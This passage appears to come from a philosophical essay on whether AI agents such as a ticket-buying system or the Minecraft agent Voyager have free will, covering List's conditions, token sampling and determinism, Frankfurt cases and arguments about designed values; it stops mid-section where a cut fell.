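We can use the mechanical account of the thermostat to predict when the heating will come on, and talk of beliefs adds nothing. The chess computer's rule is simple to describe, but nobody could write it out for every position, and an opponent can predict the next move better by assuming that the computer is trying to win. List adds in a footnote that if we have to mention the objective function to state the rule, we may not have eliminated the choice.

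The same difficulty arises for language models, because a model can be described as a function from text to probabilities, with no mention of choice. If the existence of such a description is enough to rule out free will, the ticket system fails the test along with the chess computer. If people must also be able to use the description to explain and predict what the system does, the ticket system may pass, but so may a strong chess program. List takes the second view of AI systems. He says a system could qualify if it were so complex that explaining it without intentions became unworkable in practice. He also allows free will to come in degrees, so he could accept that a chess program has a very narrow kind.

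An agential explanation must work well in its own right, even when the alternatives are poor, so complexity alone does not justify one. Nobody can calculate next month's weather from the motion of every molecule, but attributing desires to the weather doesn't help explain it. For the ticket system, an agential explanation would have to predict purchases in situations nobody had tried, such as a journey on which the refundable fare cost £60 more.

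List adds that people who want explainable AI have a reason to build systems that would pass. When a self-driving car fails to stop, users ask why, and they want an answer in terms of what the car believed was on the road and what it was trying to do. Such an answer would be easier to give if the system had stable beliefs and goals, though this is no evidence that engineers have built such a system.

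### Voyager and Spitenik

List does not try to settle whether any current system has free will. In a 2025 article in the journal *AI and Ethics*, Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University in Finland, applied List's three conditions to two agents built on large language models and concluded that both have what he calls functional free will.

In ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, Martela explained that something has functional free will if we cannot understand its behaviour from the outside without assuming that it makes free choices. ScienceBlog's *AI Has Crossed a Philosophical Threshold* reports that he contrasts this with physical free will, which would require escaping physical determinism and which people do not have either. List dislikes the contrast because it could suggest that functional free will is a lesser kind. In his view, free will belongs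 only to the level at which we describe agents, so there is no physical kind to compare it with.

Martela's first case is Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, a video game about exploring a world, gathering materials and building things. The AI Leadership Forum newsletter describes Voyager as setting its own goals, remembering what worked, planning its next moves and adapting to new surroundings without detailed direction from a user. The second case, Spitenik, is fictional. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* describes it as a killer drone with the cognitive functions of today's unmanned aircraft.

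Martela makes the same case for both. They meet the first condition because we cannot make sense of their behaviour without ascribing goals to them. An observer who knew that Voyager was trying to build a shelter could predict that it would look for wood, whereas a list of its weights would be of no use to her. They meet the second because they can reach a goal in more than one way, and choose differently in similar situations. They meet the third because their goals and intentions guide their actions, which nobody could predict without taking this into account. Martela accepts that such agents are less free than people to decide their overall purposes, but regards this as a difference of degree.

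Martela also extends the conclusion to current generative agents that use language models, a much stronger claim than List's. According to Aalto University, he holds that we need to assume the latest AI agents have free will to understand and predict them. These agents presumably include the ticket system. A chatbot that writes one poem and stops is less like Voyager, which carries memories and plans from one task to the next.

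Martela's study is a conceptual analysis of two cases, not an experiment. He took a definition of free will, described two systems, and argued that they fit it. Anyone who rejects the definition can accept his description of Voyager and still deny that it is free. The press nevertheless presented the argument as a discovery. Aalto University announced that the study "finds" that generative AI meets all three conditions, and ScienceBlog listed "key findings". The Debrief reported that Martela had determined, after careful study, that both systems met the conditions, though it added that he had looked at only two.

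Spitenik is hypothetical and has whatever capacities its description gives it, so the example can show what follows from the definition but not what any existing drone can do. Voyager exists, so researchers can test whether its behaviour can be explained without ascribing choices to it. They could check whether people who ascribe goals to Voyager predict its next moves better than people who use the best available account without goals. Different behaviour in similar situations would not be enough to show that Voyager makes choices, because the behaviour of a model that draws its tokens at random would vary anyway.

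### What usefulness to an observer can show

Searle's remark about the automatic door that "knows" when to open is an objection to this whole method. Ascribing intentions to Voyager might similarly help its users without revealing anything about Voyager.

This objection does more damage to Martela's version than to List's. Martela says that something has free will if we have to assume free choice to understand it, and he defends this by saying that we can never observe anything from the inside. List can agree with Searle that usefulness does not make anything an agent, because he claims only that explanatory success is evidence of agency. He excludes the thermostat because the mechanical explanation of it is just as good, and the same reasoning would exclude Searle's door.

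List's comparison with gravity is weaker for language models than for animals. When a crow behaves as if it wants a nut, the best explanation is probably that it does, since nobody trained it to imitate creatures that want things. A language model is trained on text written by people who constantly mention their beliefs and desires, so its output should fit an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires fairly well whether or not it has any. An agent system's actions are better evidence than its words, though they have also been shaped by training on records of how people book tickets and play games.

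Shea's *Representation and Agency* sets out a broader division between instrumentalist and realist approaches to AI agency. Instrumentalists hold that a system represents a goal if its behaviour shows the right pattern, whereas realists hold that it must contain real internal representations and compute with them. Shea adds that instrumentalists have to require some coherence among a system's representations, because they attribute those representations on the basis of its behaviour. Realists don't have to require this, but Shea argues that agents characteristically have mechanisms that keep their representations coherent.

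Looking for such mechanisms could help us assess whether the ticket system is an agent. Suppose it represented the £45 fare as refundable while comparing prices, but as non-refundable a moment later when writing to the user. If nothing in the system tended to correct the mismatch, its good purchases would be weaker evidence of agency. *Interrogating artificial agency* also holds that we need evidence about both a system's behaviour and its architecture. List's view allows for this, since other evidence can correct a misleading indicator. Martela's definition does not, because it depends only on what an outside observer has to assume.

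### Whether free will needs consciousness

List accepts that a system could meet all three of his conditions and feel nothing. Consciousness is what it is like to be a subject, from that subject's point of view, whereas an observer could establish from outside whether a system has free will as he defines it. He also thinks neither guarantees the other. He says the philosophers' "zombie", an imagined being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences, could still have intentions, options and control. A being that had experiences but never did anything would be conscious without being free. He grants that humans and other complex animals may have both.

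Part of his reason is that he prefers definitions that assume as little as possible, so that a theory of free will does not depend on a theory of consciousness. This is useful for studying AI, because researchers could investigate whether a system makes choices without first settling whether it has experiences. But the zombie example will persuade only people who already think that intentions do not require experience. List says that free will would require consciousness if intentional agency did, so the dispute is about his first condition, intentional agency.

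*Choice Paralysis* (MacBride, 2023), a master's thesis on List's earlier work on free will, argues that it does. The thesis is about agents in general and does not discuss AI. The first of its argument's two steps is that nothing an observer can find out fixes exactly what a state is about. MacBride borrows an example from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears someone say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "rabbit part" or "rabbit stage", a short slice of a rabbit's life, and every sighting fits all three. MacBride argues that only the speaker's own experience of meaning something makes the content definite.

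The second step is that an agent cannot choose between options whose content is indefinite. MacBride's example is a student, described by Jean-Paul Sartre, who had to decide whether to join the Free French forces in England or stay home with his grieving mother. The student knows what loving his mother means because he knows what it is like to care for her. Without such experience, MacBride argues, the thought "I love my mother" would have no definite meaning for him, so he could not weigh it against anything. List's account leaves out experience, so the agents it describes could end up in permanent "choice paralysis".

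MacBride accepts that the argument works only if experience fixes content, and many philosophers look to causal links or learned functions instead. MacBride replies that a single rabbit could cause any number of different thoughts, so causes do not pick out one content either. This is a difficulty for causal theories, but it does not establish the second step, because an agent can choose without fully definite contents. The ticket system has to distinguish a £45 refundable fare from a £38 non-refundable one, but not a fare from a stage of a fare, because both readings would favour the same purchase. Indefinite content would prevent a choice only if it blurred the difference between the options. MacBride could still say that a system without experience ends up with a ticket without choosing it, but that would need an argument other than the one from paralysis.

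*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of List by two philosophers of science at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, holds that a free agent must be able to revise its ultimate goals in light of its values. The critics argue that those values must matter to the agent, and that nothing can matter to a being that feels no guilt, pride or regret. The ability to revise one's goals is a plausible requirement for a richer kind of freedom, but it is less clear that this ability depends on feeling. A system might change an ultimate goal because it conflicted with others that it ranked higher, and the critics would have to show why that does not count as revising the goal in light of its values.

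They also cite experiments in which people attributed free will to robots only if they thought the robots were conscious. These results show how people use the concept rather than what free will requires. But they are more of a problem for List than for most philosophers, because he says his definition captures the common-sense understanding of free will.

List's best comparison may be with firms. Economists explain a firm's behaviour by treating it as an agent that chooses among options to make a profit, and few people think a firm feels anything beyond what its members feel. List argues that firms can meet his three conditions, so a free agent need not be a living thing. But conscious people do a firm's deliberating, so the comparison is better support for free will in something that is not an organism than for free will without any consciousness.

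### Free will without responsibility

List also separates free will from moral responsibility. Free will, as he defines it, helps describe and explain behaviour, whereas responsibility is a moral matter. On his account, responsibility requires both free will and the capacity to think in moral terms. Great apes plausibly have intentions, options and control, but they largely lack this further capacity, so we do not hold them morally responsible. An AI system could be in the same position.

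The Tehran critics think his three conditions describe only functional autonomy, which is the ability to choose and adapt without human intervention at the time. They accuse him of confusing this with the kind of free will that responsibility requires, and they distinguish three levels.

| Level | What it requires | Which AI systems have it |
|---|---|---|
| Functional autonomy | Pursuing fixed goals flexibly | Self-driving cars, language models on routine tasks |
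| Strong free will | Revising ultimate goals in the light of values, which the critics think requires consciousness and emotion | None at present |
| Moral responsibility | Sensitivity to norms and the ability to reflect on one's reasons, as well as strong free will | None at present |

The accusation is partly unfair, since List says explicitly that meeting his conditions is not enough to make an agent responsible. The critics also claim that he treats descriptions at the level of agency as convenient summaries with no causal force, but this is hard to reconcile with his third condition, where intentions are genuine causes. Their stronger objection is that his conditions don't separately require the ability to revise one's ultimate goals. If the ticket system can choose between fares but can never question whether saving users from losses is worthwhile, he can still count it as free. He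 could reply that its freedom is narrow, but the critics would not call that free will.

They think the name matters because it could give developers an excuse. A company whose system did harm could say that the system made the decision, not anyone at the company. Some of the publicity for Martela's article gives grounds for this worry. Aalto University, for example, says that responsibility may move from the developer to the AI agent. Martela is more cautious in ZME Science. He says that if a dog attacks a child, we blame the dog and try to train it, but the owner is still responsible. He thinks the developer of a drone likewise has the main responsibility.

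The excuse is poor even if List's definition is correct. An employer may have to compensate a customer for a clerk's mistake though the clerk acted freely. Similarly, the company behind the ticket system could owe the user her £7 whether or not the system chose the fare.

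## Determinism, random sampling and the ability to do otherwise

The user who wanted the £38 ticket might complain that the system could have bought it. In one sense she is probably right, because the software draws each token at random and might buy the cheaper ticket if she sent the same request again. List's second condition for free will requires alternative possibilities. Whether random variation meets this condition depends on where the variation comes from.

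### One draw, step by step

Suppose the chatbot has written "rain drums on a" and the model gives three possible next words the scores 2 ("tin"), 1 ("slate") and 0 ("glass"). A real model scores every token in a vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands, but the arithmetic is the same. The software divides each score by a setting called the temperature, raises e (about 2.718) to the power of the result, and divides each of these figures by their total. At temperature 1 the figures are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so "tin" has a probability of 7.39 ÷ 11.11, or 0.67.

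| Setting | "tin" | "slate" | "glass" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Greedy decoding always takes the word with the highest score. Developers usually call this temperature zero, although nobody can actually divide by zero.

The model produces the scores, but whoever runs it sets the temperature. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service system with four possible next steps, one of which is to deny the customer's request. With the same scores, the probability of a denial rises from about 0.1 per cent at temperature 0.5 to about 8 per cent at temperature 2.

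The software makes the draw with a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that calculates a random-looking series of numbers from a starting value called the seed. At temperature 1, a number below 0.67 gives "tin", one between 0.67 and 0.91 gives "slate", and anything higher gives "glass". If the generator produces 0.80, the software picks "slate", and the same seed will produce 0.80 and "slate" again. Hydari and Iqbal conclude that once the seed, weights, input, decoding method and numerical environment are fixed, the output is a deterministic function of them.

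### Why outputs vary at temperature zero

Greedy decoding uses no random numbers, so the same prompt should always give the same text. In deployed systems it often doesn't, because computers round results, which makes the order of additions matter. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 if the machine adds from the left, because each 4 is lost in rounding. If it adds the two 4s first, the answer is 1,010. Servers process several users' requests in a batch, and the batch affects the order of additions. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the resulting tiny differences can change which token ranks first when two scores are nearly equal. The two texts can then diverge.

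*The Unseen Variable* reports that in 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero on a large Qwen3 model and got 80 different texts. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the main cause is the changing load on the servers, which changes the size of the batches in which requests are processed. When the company switched to calculation routines whose results do not depend on the batch, all 1,000 texts were identical. Repeatable output is therefore possible, but it is slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 per cent for a system that can also repeat its random draws from a fixed seed.

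The same numerical effects alter the probabilities when the temperature is above zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared several models, processors and batch sizes and found that probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly changed, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 changed significantly. The probabilities of "tin" and "slate" are both in that range at temperature 1. The differences can add up over a long task. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites studies in which accuracy on the same set of tests varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero.

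All of this variation is compatible with determinism, since a complete description of the servers, including every other request in the batch, would still determine the output. It also gives the system no control. If the roof is slate because a stranger's request arrived at the same moment, the change was not up to the chatbot.

### The luck objection

Developers could replace the generator with a device that measures photons hitting a half-silvered mirror. On the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics, nothing in the past determines whether a photon passes through. The ticket system could then have bought the other ticket even if everything up to that moment had been the same. Many incompatibilists require this kind of open future for free will.

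However, an open future of this kind seems to leave the purchase to chance. Robert Kane, who defends undetermined free will, admits this difficulty in a passage that List quotes in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*. If nothing determines whether an action happens, it seems to happen by luck, and an action that happens by luck is not one the agent does freely.

"Luck" is vague, and Kokko (2023), in *How to Amend Christian List's Theory on Free Will*, restates the objection in terms of reasons-responsiveness, the ability to act on the reasons one has. Suppose an agent correctly sees that A is better than B. If her reasons don't determine what she does, she may do B anyway, and the more often this happens, the less she responds to reasons. Adding that she caused the undetermined act doesn't answer the objection, because she still ends up with the worse option. A one-in-a-million chance of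 doing B would hardly matter, but only because she would hardly ever do B.

If the ticket system has good reason to buy the refundable fare and does so with a probability of 0.87, then in about 13 of every 100 runs it buys the cheap ticket for no reason. Sampling with a quantum device would make these lapses undetermined, but they would still be lapses. Random draws do no harm when the reasons are evenly balanced, as they may be between a tin roof and a slate one, but even then the draw adds nothing that we could credit to the system.

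The probabilities are up to the system, if anything here is. Suppose the user mentions that her plans are firm, and the probability that the system picks the cheap fare rises from 0.13 to 0.9. The random draw cannot explain this change, because the rise happens before the draw.

### The levels argument

List wants to keep alternative possibilities without relying on chance. He argues that a system can be deterministic under a detailed description and indeterministic under a coarser one. Suppose a machine is in one of two micro-states, a or b. Fixed rules lead from a to c and from b to d, so the machine is deterministic when described in detail. An observer who can tell c from d, but not a from b, sees only the coarse state {a, b} at first. Given what she sees, the machine has two possible futures.

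List uses a larger model with six moments in time, in which the coarse histories branch even though no detailed history does. He thinks mental states are coarse in this way. Many different patterns of nerve firing could amount to wanting chocolate and believing there is some in the kitchen, and those patterns could lead to different actions. In the ticket example, the micro-state would include the seed and every number in the computation, while the coarse state might be "has compared the two fares and is about to buy". Many seeds fit this description, and some lead to the £45 ticket and others to the £38 one.

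An obvious objection is that the second future only reflects the observer's ignorance, since anyone who knew that the machine was in state a would know that c came next. List answers that this only restates the machine's determinism at the detailed level, which he has already granted. The coarse state {a, b} does not fix the future no matter how much anyone knows. He adds that we should ask what agents can do at the level where our best theories describe agents, just as we study unemployment through economics and do not doubt that it exists merely because it is absent from quantum mechanics.

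He also denies that open options amount to randomness. When economists explain a purchase, they distinguish the things a customer could buy from the thing she will buy. She has options if there is more than one thing she could buy, even if her reasons make her choice easy to predict.

### The atomic slit

In *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, Wright accepts that the toy model is coherent but doubts that it captures what people mean by "could have done otherwise". He imagines a deterministic machine that fires atoms at a slit. A red light comes on if an atom goes through, and a green light comes on if it hits the surround. Small differences in calibration lead to different results, so at the coarse level both lights are always possible. The question is whether, on a firing that produced a red light, the light could have been green.

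On List's account, this firing could have produced green, because some micro-states that fit the same coarse description lead to green. Suppose a detector had measured the atom's velocity just after release, and past firings show that atoms with this velocity always go through. Wright thinks it would then make no sense to say this firing could have produced green. We could still say the machine sometimes produces green, but that is a claim about other firings. He concludes that facts at the detailed level limit what is possible at the coarse one. Similarly, if physics determined that the atoms of your body would be in London all Saturday, you could not have spent the day in Manchester.

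Nobody has a detector of this kind for human beings, but engineers can come close to one for a language model. They can record the seed and the state of the computation, rerun it, and get the same ticket every time. "It could have bought the £38 ticket" then seems to mean only that the system would have bought it with a different seed.

This does not refute List, because the coarse description still leaves two outcomes open even for the engineer with the recording. But the coarse description of Wright's machine also leaves two outcomes open, and nobody thinks the machine chooses which light comes on. Coarse-graining alone can therefore make more than one outcome really possible without giving the system options. For List, possible outcomes become options when an agent selects among them according to its goals, which is his first condition. The levels argument removes one reason for denying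 that a deterministic system could choose, but it is not evidence that any system does.

It also depends on having a well-supported theory for choosing the right coarse description. Psychology and economics supply such theories for people. We could group the ticket system's micro-states in many ways, and only some groupings would leave both purchases open.

Wright also objects that the theories List relies on could succeed in explaining what people do even if nobody deserved blame for anything, just as an anthropologist can explain an ancient ritual without showing that it was justified. List replied, in correspondence with Wright, that talk of responsibility belongs to the level of agents, not particles. Wright agrees, but points out that people might still be tacitly assuming an undetermined future whenever they blame one another. If they are, the options in List's account would be real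 but not enough for blame.

### Open options and a settled choice

Kokko raises the luck objection against List's own theory. List and Wlodek Rabinowicz had answered it by distinguishing the options possible for an agent from the ones she endorses. On their account, Luther endorsed only refusing to recant, which makes the refusal his own. Kokko asks whether Luther, given what he endorsed, might still have recanted. If so, he was lucky that he didn't. If not, his psychology settled the outcome, and List holds that determinism at the psychological level would rule out free will.

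Kokko accepts the second answer and changes the theory to fit it. He divides a choice into a set of options and a function that selects one of them. The options alone must leave the outcome open, or something other than the agent's reasons would restrict her. The selection should be deterministic, because her reasons would not otherwise control the result. He points out that this matches how people think when they deliberate. Someone comparing two jobs expects to find out which is better and then take it, and she would see little point in comparing them if she might take either one afterwards.

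If Kokko is right, randomness makes a generative AI system a worse candidate for freedom. Greedy decoding makes it only a slightly better one, because a system that always picks the highest-scoring token may still not respond to reasons. His example of an unfree agent is Alice, a kleptomaniac who steals whenever she is in a shop. Her behaviour follows a simple law, but she is unfree because the law holds even when she has good reasons not to steal.

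We also have to decide what counts as the choice. Hydari and Iqbal distinguish variation in tokens from variation in actions. The ticket system might word its reasoning differently in each of 100 runs and still buy the £45 ticket every time. Random sampling would then leave its purchase effectively fixed and would not weaken its response to reasons. In a less stable system, one unlucky token early in the reasoning could lead to a different purchase.

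### Frankfurt's case against alternatives

Perhaps freedom does not require alternatives. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a man named Black who wants Jones to perform a certain action and can make him do it, but will interfere only if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided the action, yet he seems just as responsible as if Black had never existed.

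Developers sometimes add safeguards to agent systems that work like Black, the would-be intervener in Frankfurt's thought experiment. Suppose a separate program checks each order and would change any non-refundable ticket to a refundable one, but the ticket system selects a refundable fare without any correction. A non-refundable ticket was never a possible outcome, yet the checking program played no part in the purchase. Whether the purchase was the system's own choice must therefore depend on the process that actually led to it.

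Critics such as Kane and David Widerker reply that Black needs some sign of what Jones is about to decide. If the sign guarantees the decision, the example assumes determinism, and an incompatibilist will not agree that Jones is responsible. If it doesn't, Jones could still have decided otherwise. Frankfurt's case is therefore most persuasive to people who don't believe that determinism rules out responsibility. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza agree with Frankfurt that people can be responsible without alternatives, but add the condition that what produces their actions must respond to reasons.

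Predictability threatens freedom even less than a lack of alternatives does. List dislikes alcohol and always orders a soft drink in restaurants. His friends can predict his order because they know his reasons, and the order is still up to him. Alice's thefts are equally predictable, but one can predict them without considering any reasons she has.

An engineer can predict the ticket system perfectly by running an exact copy, but this does not count for or against its freedom. If someone could predict its purchases just from how firm the user's plans were and how much extra a refundable fare cost, that would be more informative, and the system would resemble List in the restaurant. If it bought refundable tickets whatever the user said, it would resemble Alice.

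### Keshet's argument from commitment

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, agrees that free will does not require indeterminism and argues that language models lack it for other reasons. The argument has four premises:

1. Moral responsibility requires commitment-bearing agency, meaning that an agent can answer for what it does, justify it or disown it.
2. Such agency requires original intentionality and the capacity to regard one's actions as one's own.
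3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Systems built on transformers have neither original intentionality nor this capacity.

It follows that these systems lack free will in this sense and are not morally responsible for anything.

Keshet supports the first premise by comparing a liar with someone who hurts a bystander during an epileptic seizure. The lie expresses a commitment, though a bad one, while the movements in the seizure express none. Keshet considers sampling more like the seizure, because the software draws from a learned distribution without weighing the alternatives or committing to the result. Keshet says the same of reasoning models that generate several candidate answers and keep the most frequent one, because they do not compare the candidates as competing reasons.

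Keshet is right that the draw is not a choice, but a choice could still take place before it. Someone who narrows forty restaurants down to two and then tosses a coin leaves the last step to chance, but her shortlist still reflects her reasons. The model's scores are like the shortlist, so the argument has to show that they do not reflect reasons either.

Keshet replies to functionalists that equivalent input–output behaviour does not establish that a system's states mean anything to it or that it owns its outputs. This counts against judging by behaviour alone, but functionalists are concerned with the causal roles of internal states, which can differ between two systems with the same inputs and outputs. The reply therefore does not address their main claim, and the fourth premise has to rest on the arguments about meaning that Keshet cites from Searle and Harnad.

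Keshet grants compatibilists that a determined action can be free if it responds to reasons, but argues that transformers don't meet this condition because statistical correlations govern their behaviour instead.

### From statistics to reasons

That last step does not follow as it stands, because a mechanism can be statistical and also respond to reasons. "Statistical" describes how training determined the weights and the probabilistic form of the output, while "responds to reasons" describes how the output would change if the reasons were different.

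List quotes the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that a network trained only to predict tokens might develop something like beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps it predict them. They call it "largely an empirical matter" whether this has happened. Keshet also says that developers use sampling only after training. This is true of pre-training, but in reinforcement learning the model samples whole answers during training, and for mathematical problems the training favours whatever internal processes lead to correct answers. Those processes might respond to reasons, or they might be shortcuts that happen to work on the training problems.

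Suppose the ticket system buys the cheap fare when the user says that her plans are firm, which looks like a response to a reason. If it also bought the cheap fare when she said that she might have to cancel a visit to her law firm, it would be reacting to the word "firm", and Keshet's description would fit it well. The description would fit much less well if the system bought the cheap fare when she said "nothing will stop me going" and the refundable one when she said she might have to cancel the law firm visit, although the mechanism would be equally statistical in both cases.

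Keshet's point about ownership does not depend on this step. A model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and defend breaking them in another, and Keshet argues that it has no capacity to reconcile the two positions or to treat either as binding. How much this proves depends on whether the agent is the model or the running conversation. If it is the model, the same agent has taken both positions and stands by neither, but if it is the conversation, two different agents may have disagreed. Putting both claims to the system in a single conversation would be a better test. If it gave up whichever one the user seemed to dislike, it would be hard to say it was committed to either.

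## Whether a system trained to have its values can be free

Suppose the ticket system responds perfectly to reasons and always buys the fare that suits the user's plans. It does this because its goal is to save users from losses, and it has that goal because developers rewarded outputs that served it. One can object that the developers chose what the system would value, so its choices are really theirs. This differs from Kant's complaint about heteronomy, which applies to anyone who acts on a desire, whatever the desire's origin. If the objection is sound, making the system more capable would not make its choices its own, because more skilful developers would only instil their chosen values more reliably.

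### Designed agents and manipulated people

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä argue that even a robot with every relevant capacity, including consciousness and the ability to reflect on its values, might not be responsible for what it does, because of how it acquired those capacities. Critics of robot responsibility usually point to a capacity that robots lack, such as emotion, and engineers reply that they can build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä avoid this exchange because their argument doesn't depend on robots lacking any capacity.

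Alfred Mele imagines two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works twelve hours a day and loves it. Beth is just as talented but values many other things more than work, for reasons she has thought through over years. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he secretly hires brainwashers to replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it as much, and approves of her new life whenever she reflects on it. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. Since the two are now alike in every relevant psychological respect, the difference in autonomy must lie in their histories.

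Hakli and Mäkelä think that programming a robot is closer to what happened to Beth than to an ordinary upbringing. They use Mele's notion of a compelled attitude, which is roughly a value or desire that an agent can do nothing to get rid of and did not arrange to be stuck with. An agent can have compelled attitudes from the moment of its creation. As a contrast, they imagine a soldier's son who adopts his tyrannical father's values, becomes a mercenary, and after years of killing gives up nearly everything he believed in to become a peace activist. They doubt that a robot could change its values in this way.

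Hakli and Mäkelä argue that learning does not free a robot from its built-in objective, because without one it would have no motive to learn or do anything. Reinforcement learning, for example, requires a reward function, a rule for scoring outcomes. They treat this function as a desire that the robot cannot get rid of and that guides everything it learns.

This description probably does not fit a language model. The reward is a score that separate software uses to adjust the model's weights during training, and the finished model need not calculate it when it books a ticket. The model retains whatever dispositions the training produced. These may be just as hard to shed, but the use of a reward in training does not show that they are.

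Hakli and Mäkelä also say that the source of a compelled attitude need not be an agent, which makes it harder to confine the argument to machines. Many parents never chose to care about their children and could not stop if they tried. If actions that come from such attitudes are not fully the agent's own, then much of what people do for their families is not fully their own either.

### How much a design controls

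Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He distinguishes limiting what someone can do from controlling what she wants. Suppose X secretly blocks every action of Y's that would not harm Z. Y can still be responsible for the harm she chooses, since it may be what she wants. But if X tampers with Y's mind so that she cannot conceive of sparing Z, the choice is no longer freely hers. Robert Kane calls this second kind of manipulation covert non-constraining control, because the victim does what she wants, but someone else has arranged for her to want it.

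Courtenage argues that a design has the same effect on a machine. Its makers want some assurance that it will achieve their goal, so they fix the beliefs and desires that will guide its choices. Companies have designs too, but he exempts them because their human members have wills that the design does not control. A board, for example, can adopt an environmental policy that the founders never considered. A machine that rewrites its own code has no such source outside its design, he says, because it judges each revision by standards that come from the original design.

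That last argument is too strong. The soldier's son also began his reassessment with standards he had acquired, presumably in part from his upbringing, and everyone has to evaluate their values from some standpoint. Freedom depends on whether the original standards allow enough criticism of one another to lead to conclusions their source did not intend.

Courtenage imagines a robot whose only goal is to make people happy by being happy itself, and which has to learn how from the happy people it meets. He allows that this design might be abstract enough to leave the robot responsible for what it does, but he doesn't say how abstract a design must be, or how one could define that threshold.

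Language models complicate Courtenage's account further, since he holds that manipulation excuses an agent only if it is total. Most of a model's training text came from people who had no plans for the model. Developers selected the text and later trained the model towards a certain character, but they did not invent the text's ideas about loyalty, thrift or regret. Courtenage could answer that a company's members exercise their freedom when the company decides, while the people who wrote old novels take no part in the ticket purchase. Even so, developers have to test a trained model to find out what it will do, so they have much less assurance than he thinks a design provides.

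### Diana and Ernie

Unlike Beth, who had values of her own before she was brainwashed, a new AI system has none to lose. Mele's zygote argument (2006) is a closer parallel. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She works out from the laws of nature and the state of the universe that a particular zygote, or fertilised egg, will grow into a man who brings the event about, so she assembles it atom by atom in a woman named Mary. Thirty years later the man, Ernie, deliberates rationally, judges the action best, and performs it. He is sane, well informed and self-controlled, and he does not act on any compelled desire. In a later variation, Diana plans everything Ernie ever does.

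Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, quotes the argument that Mele builds on this story. In slightly simplified form, it runs:

1. Because of the way Diana produced his zygote in a deterministic universe, Ernie is not free or morally responsible for anything.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, this way of producing a zygote does not differ significantly from the normal way in a deterministic universe.
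3. Therefore determinism rules out freedom and responsibility.

The first premise rests on the intuition that Ernie is carrying out Diana's plan, however sensible his reasoning. To support the second, Mele imagines another deterministic universe in which blind forces produce an identical zygote in Mary, and this Ernie lives the same life. Neither Ernie had any say over his zygote, the laws of nature or the rest of the universe, so it is hard to see why one would be freer than the other. Mele is undecided about the first premise, so he does not endorse the conclusion.

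We can put an AI system in Ernie's place and reason in either direction. Someone convinced that no designed machine is free can add that a human being whose actions are determined is in no better position, and conclude that nobody is free if determinism is true. Someone convinced that ordinary people are free even if determinism is true can use the same second premise to conclude that Ernie is free, and that being designed does not by itself make a machine unfree. This second conclusion does not show that any AI system is free, because Mele stipulates that Ernie deliberates well and controls himself, and whether any AI system does so has to be established separately.

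### Three compatibilist replies

Fischer rejects the first premise with a different story. John and Mary use contraception, it fails, and they have Ernie. Whether they intended to conceive seems irrelevant to whether Ernie is responsible for what he does thirty years later. Fischer adds detail step by step until the parents conceive at a chosen moment so that Ernie will perform that later action, and he sees no point at which Ernie's responsibility disappears. Replacing the parents with Diana should not change this. Fischer concedes that readers who start with Diana may reason the other way, and calls the result a stalemate. Even so, a stalemate leaves opponents of AI freedom without a proof that design excludes it.

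In *Aborting the zygote argument*, Kearns (2011) poses a dilemma about why Ernie is supposed to be unfree. If determinism alone makes him unfree, the zygote argument is circular. If Diana's manipulation contributes, Ernie differs from ordinary people in a relevant way, and his lack of freedom need not extend to them. Kearns also describes versions in which Diana miscalculates and Ernie lives a life she never planned, or in which he discovers her plan and rebels. Few people other than committed incompatibilists would call these Ernies unfree, though their universes are just as deterministic. Kearns defends human freedom without taking a position on Ernie's, so someone who accepts his reply can consistently hold that people are free and designed machines are not.

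Schlosser's *Manipulation and the zygote argument* challenges the second premise. Diana could not control thirty years of behaviour through a zygote alone. She also has to place it where every later circumstance will interact with it as she wants, so Ernie and his surroundings are deliberately matched, unlike ordinary people and theirs. Schlosser distinguishes formative circumstances, which shape a self that is not yet responsible, from transformative ones, which change the self with its own participation, and eliciting ones, which only bring out existing character. An adult who breaks a promise may be as responsible as ever if Diana arranged only the circumstances in which he broke it, but Schlosser thinks his freedom is clearly affected if she arranged all three kinds throughout his life.

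Developers fall between those cases. They deliberately arrange nearly all of a model's formative circumstances, from the choice of training text to the scoring of answers. But they did not arrange for a particular woman to want a ticket to Leeds on Friday, or foresee what the system would buy for her. So even on Schlosser's view, the system is not in Ernie's position, although its developers controlled its formative period much more closely than anyone usually controls a child's.

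### Present structure and past history

These replies reflect a division between structural and historical theories of freedom. Structural theories hold that an agent's freedom depends only on how its desires, values and capacities fit together now, while historical theories hold that it also depends on how the agent came to have them. In the doctoral thesis *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) uses Harry Frankfurt as an example of a structural theorist. Frankfurt held that people act freely when they identify with the desires that move them. He accepted that a manipulator could create a free agent, since "it is what we are, rather than the history of our development, that counts".

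The theories give different verdicts on Beth and Ernie:

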